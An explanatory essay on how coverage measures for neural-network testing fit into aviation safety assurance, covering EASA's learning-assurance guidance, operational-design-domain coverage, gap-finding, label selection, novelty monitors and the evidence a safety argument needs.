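The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, on machine learning for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A central part of it is learning assurance. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from Germany's aerospace centre, describes this as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. Developers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning component has to work, and use it to manage their data.

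*Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) addresses EASA's demand for completeness by measuring how much of the operational design domain the data cover, using an aircraft collision-avoidance system as its example. Its units of coverage are operating conditions instead of neurons or features. For such a system, these might be ranges of altitude or closing speed, which an engineer can compare with the conditions an aircraft will meet. The German paper notes that EASA specifies some properties of the domain but leaves its format and the method for defining it to developers.

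EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA, the project examined how representative the data are, what guarantees exist that a model will generalise to new data, and the model and learning algorithm themselves. The first two topics correspond closely to the fourth premise, since both concern whether results on the available data will hold when the model is in use.

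In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

A test suite could cover all the operating conditions that engineers listed without covering the network's hidden features, or the reverse. It might include every altitude and closing speed but leave a feature interval empty because the network has learned to respond to something the engineers didn't list. Or it might fill every feature interval using data from only half the altitudes. Comparing the reports on both kinds of coverage could be more useful than either report alone.

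### Uses that don't require a claim of safety

Coverage is more useful for finding gaps to investigate than for deciding that no more investigation is needed. Ashmore and Banks suggest using it to compare how the network represents the training data and an independent test set. Suppose 8% of training images fall into a feature interval that contains only 0.1% of the test images. The test set then provides little evidence about a common kind of input, and the developer can look at the training images to see what is missing. If an interval instead contains many test images and hardly any training images, it may be worth collecting more training data.

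They also suggest that developers could choose between networks with similar performance by selecting the one with better coverage. This is less convincing, because Dong and colleagues found that networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust by one measure.

Guo and colleagues describe selecting inputs, ranking them and removing redundant ones as ways to reduce the cost of labelling. If a company has a million unlabelled images and can afford to label 2,000, it could label 1,500 at random to estimate the failure rate and choose the other 500 to fill sparse feature intervals. If none of the random images fail, they support an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate. The other 500 may reveal problems too rare to appear in the random sample.

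**Flagging unfamiliar inputs.** A monitor such as the one by Berthier and colleagues can flag inputs whose feature values are rare or absent in the training data. The system can then slow down, ask a person or switch to a simpler method. But when unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of ordinary inputs. Then only about one alarm in 12 is real. That may be acceptable if an alarm makes a vehicle slow down slightly, but not if it makes the vehicle stop on a motorway.

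### What else a safety argument needs

None of these uses replaces the other evidence. A safety argument for a neural network needs at least the following:

| Claim | Evidence | What coverage can add |
|---|---|---|
| The tests match the conditions of use | A description of the operating conditions and recent data from service | Differences between test data and service data |
| Failures are rare in ordinary use | A fresh random sample with a reliable oracle | Nothing directly |
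| The network handles rare but dangerous situations | Many tests of each hazard that experts have identified | Candidates for situations that the experts missed |
| Nobody has planted a trigger | Control over the training data and the finished model, and backdoor detection | Little, unless a test happens to contain the trigger |
| A wrong answer doesn't lead directly to harm | Tests of the whole system, including fallbacks and human control | Warnings about unfamiliar inputs |
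| The evidence remains valid | Continued checks in service and new tests after each change | Signs that the inputs have changed |

The random sample and the hazard tests provide most of the evidence on whether the network itself is safe. If hazard tests find that a network fails on one in ten images of people lying in the road, a low overall failure rate does not make it safe, because each failure is so harmful. Developers therefore have to report the hazard test results separately and decide in advance what failure rate they would accept for each hazard.

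The coverage report is most useful as a list of gaps with an explanation for each, much as in avionics. For an empty interval, the developer might record that the suite needs more night images, that no realistic input can produce the value, or that nobody knows what the feature represents. In the last case, the developer should intervene on the feature to test whether the network uses it. If it does, the gap may matter, and the developer should look for realistic inputs that reach the interval before the system goes into service.
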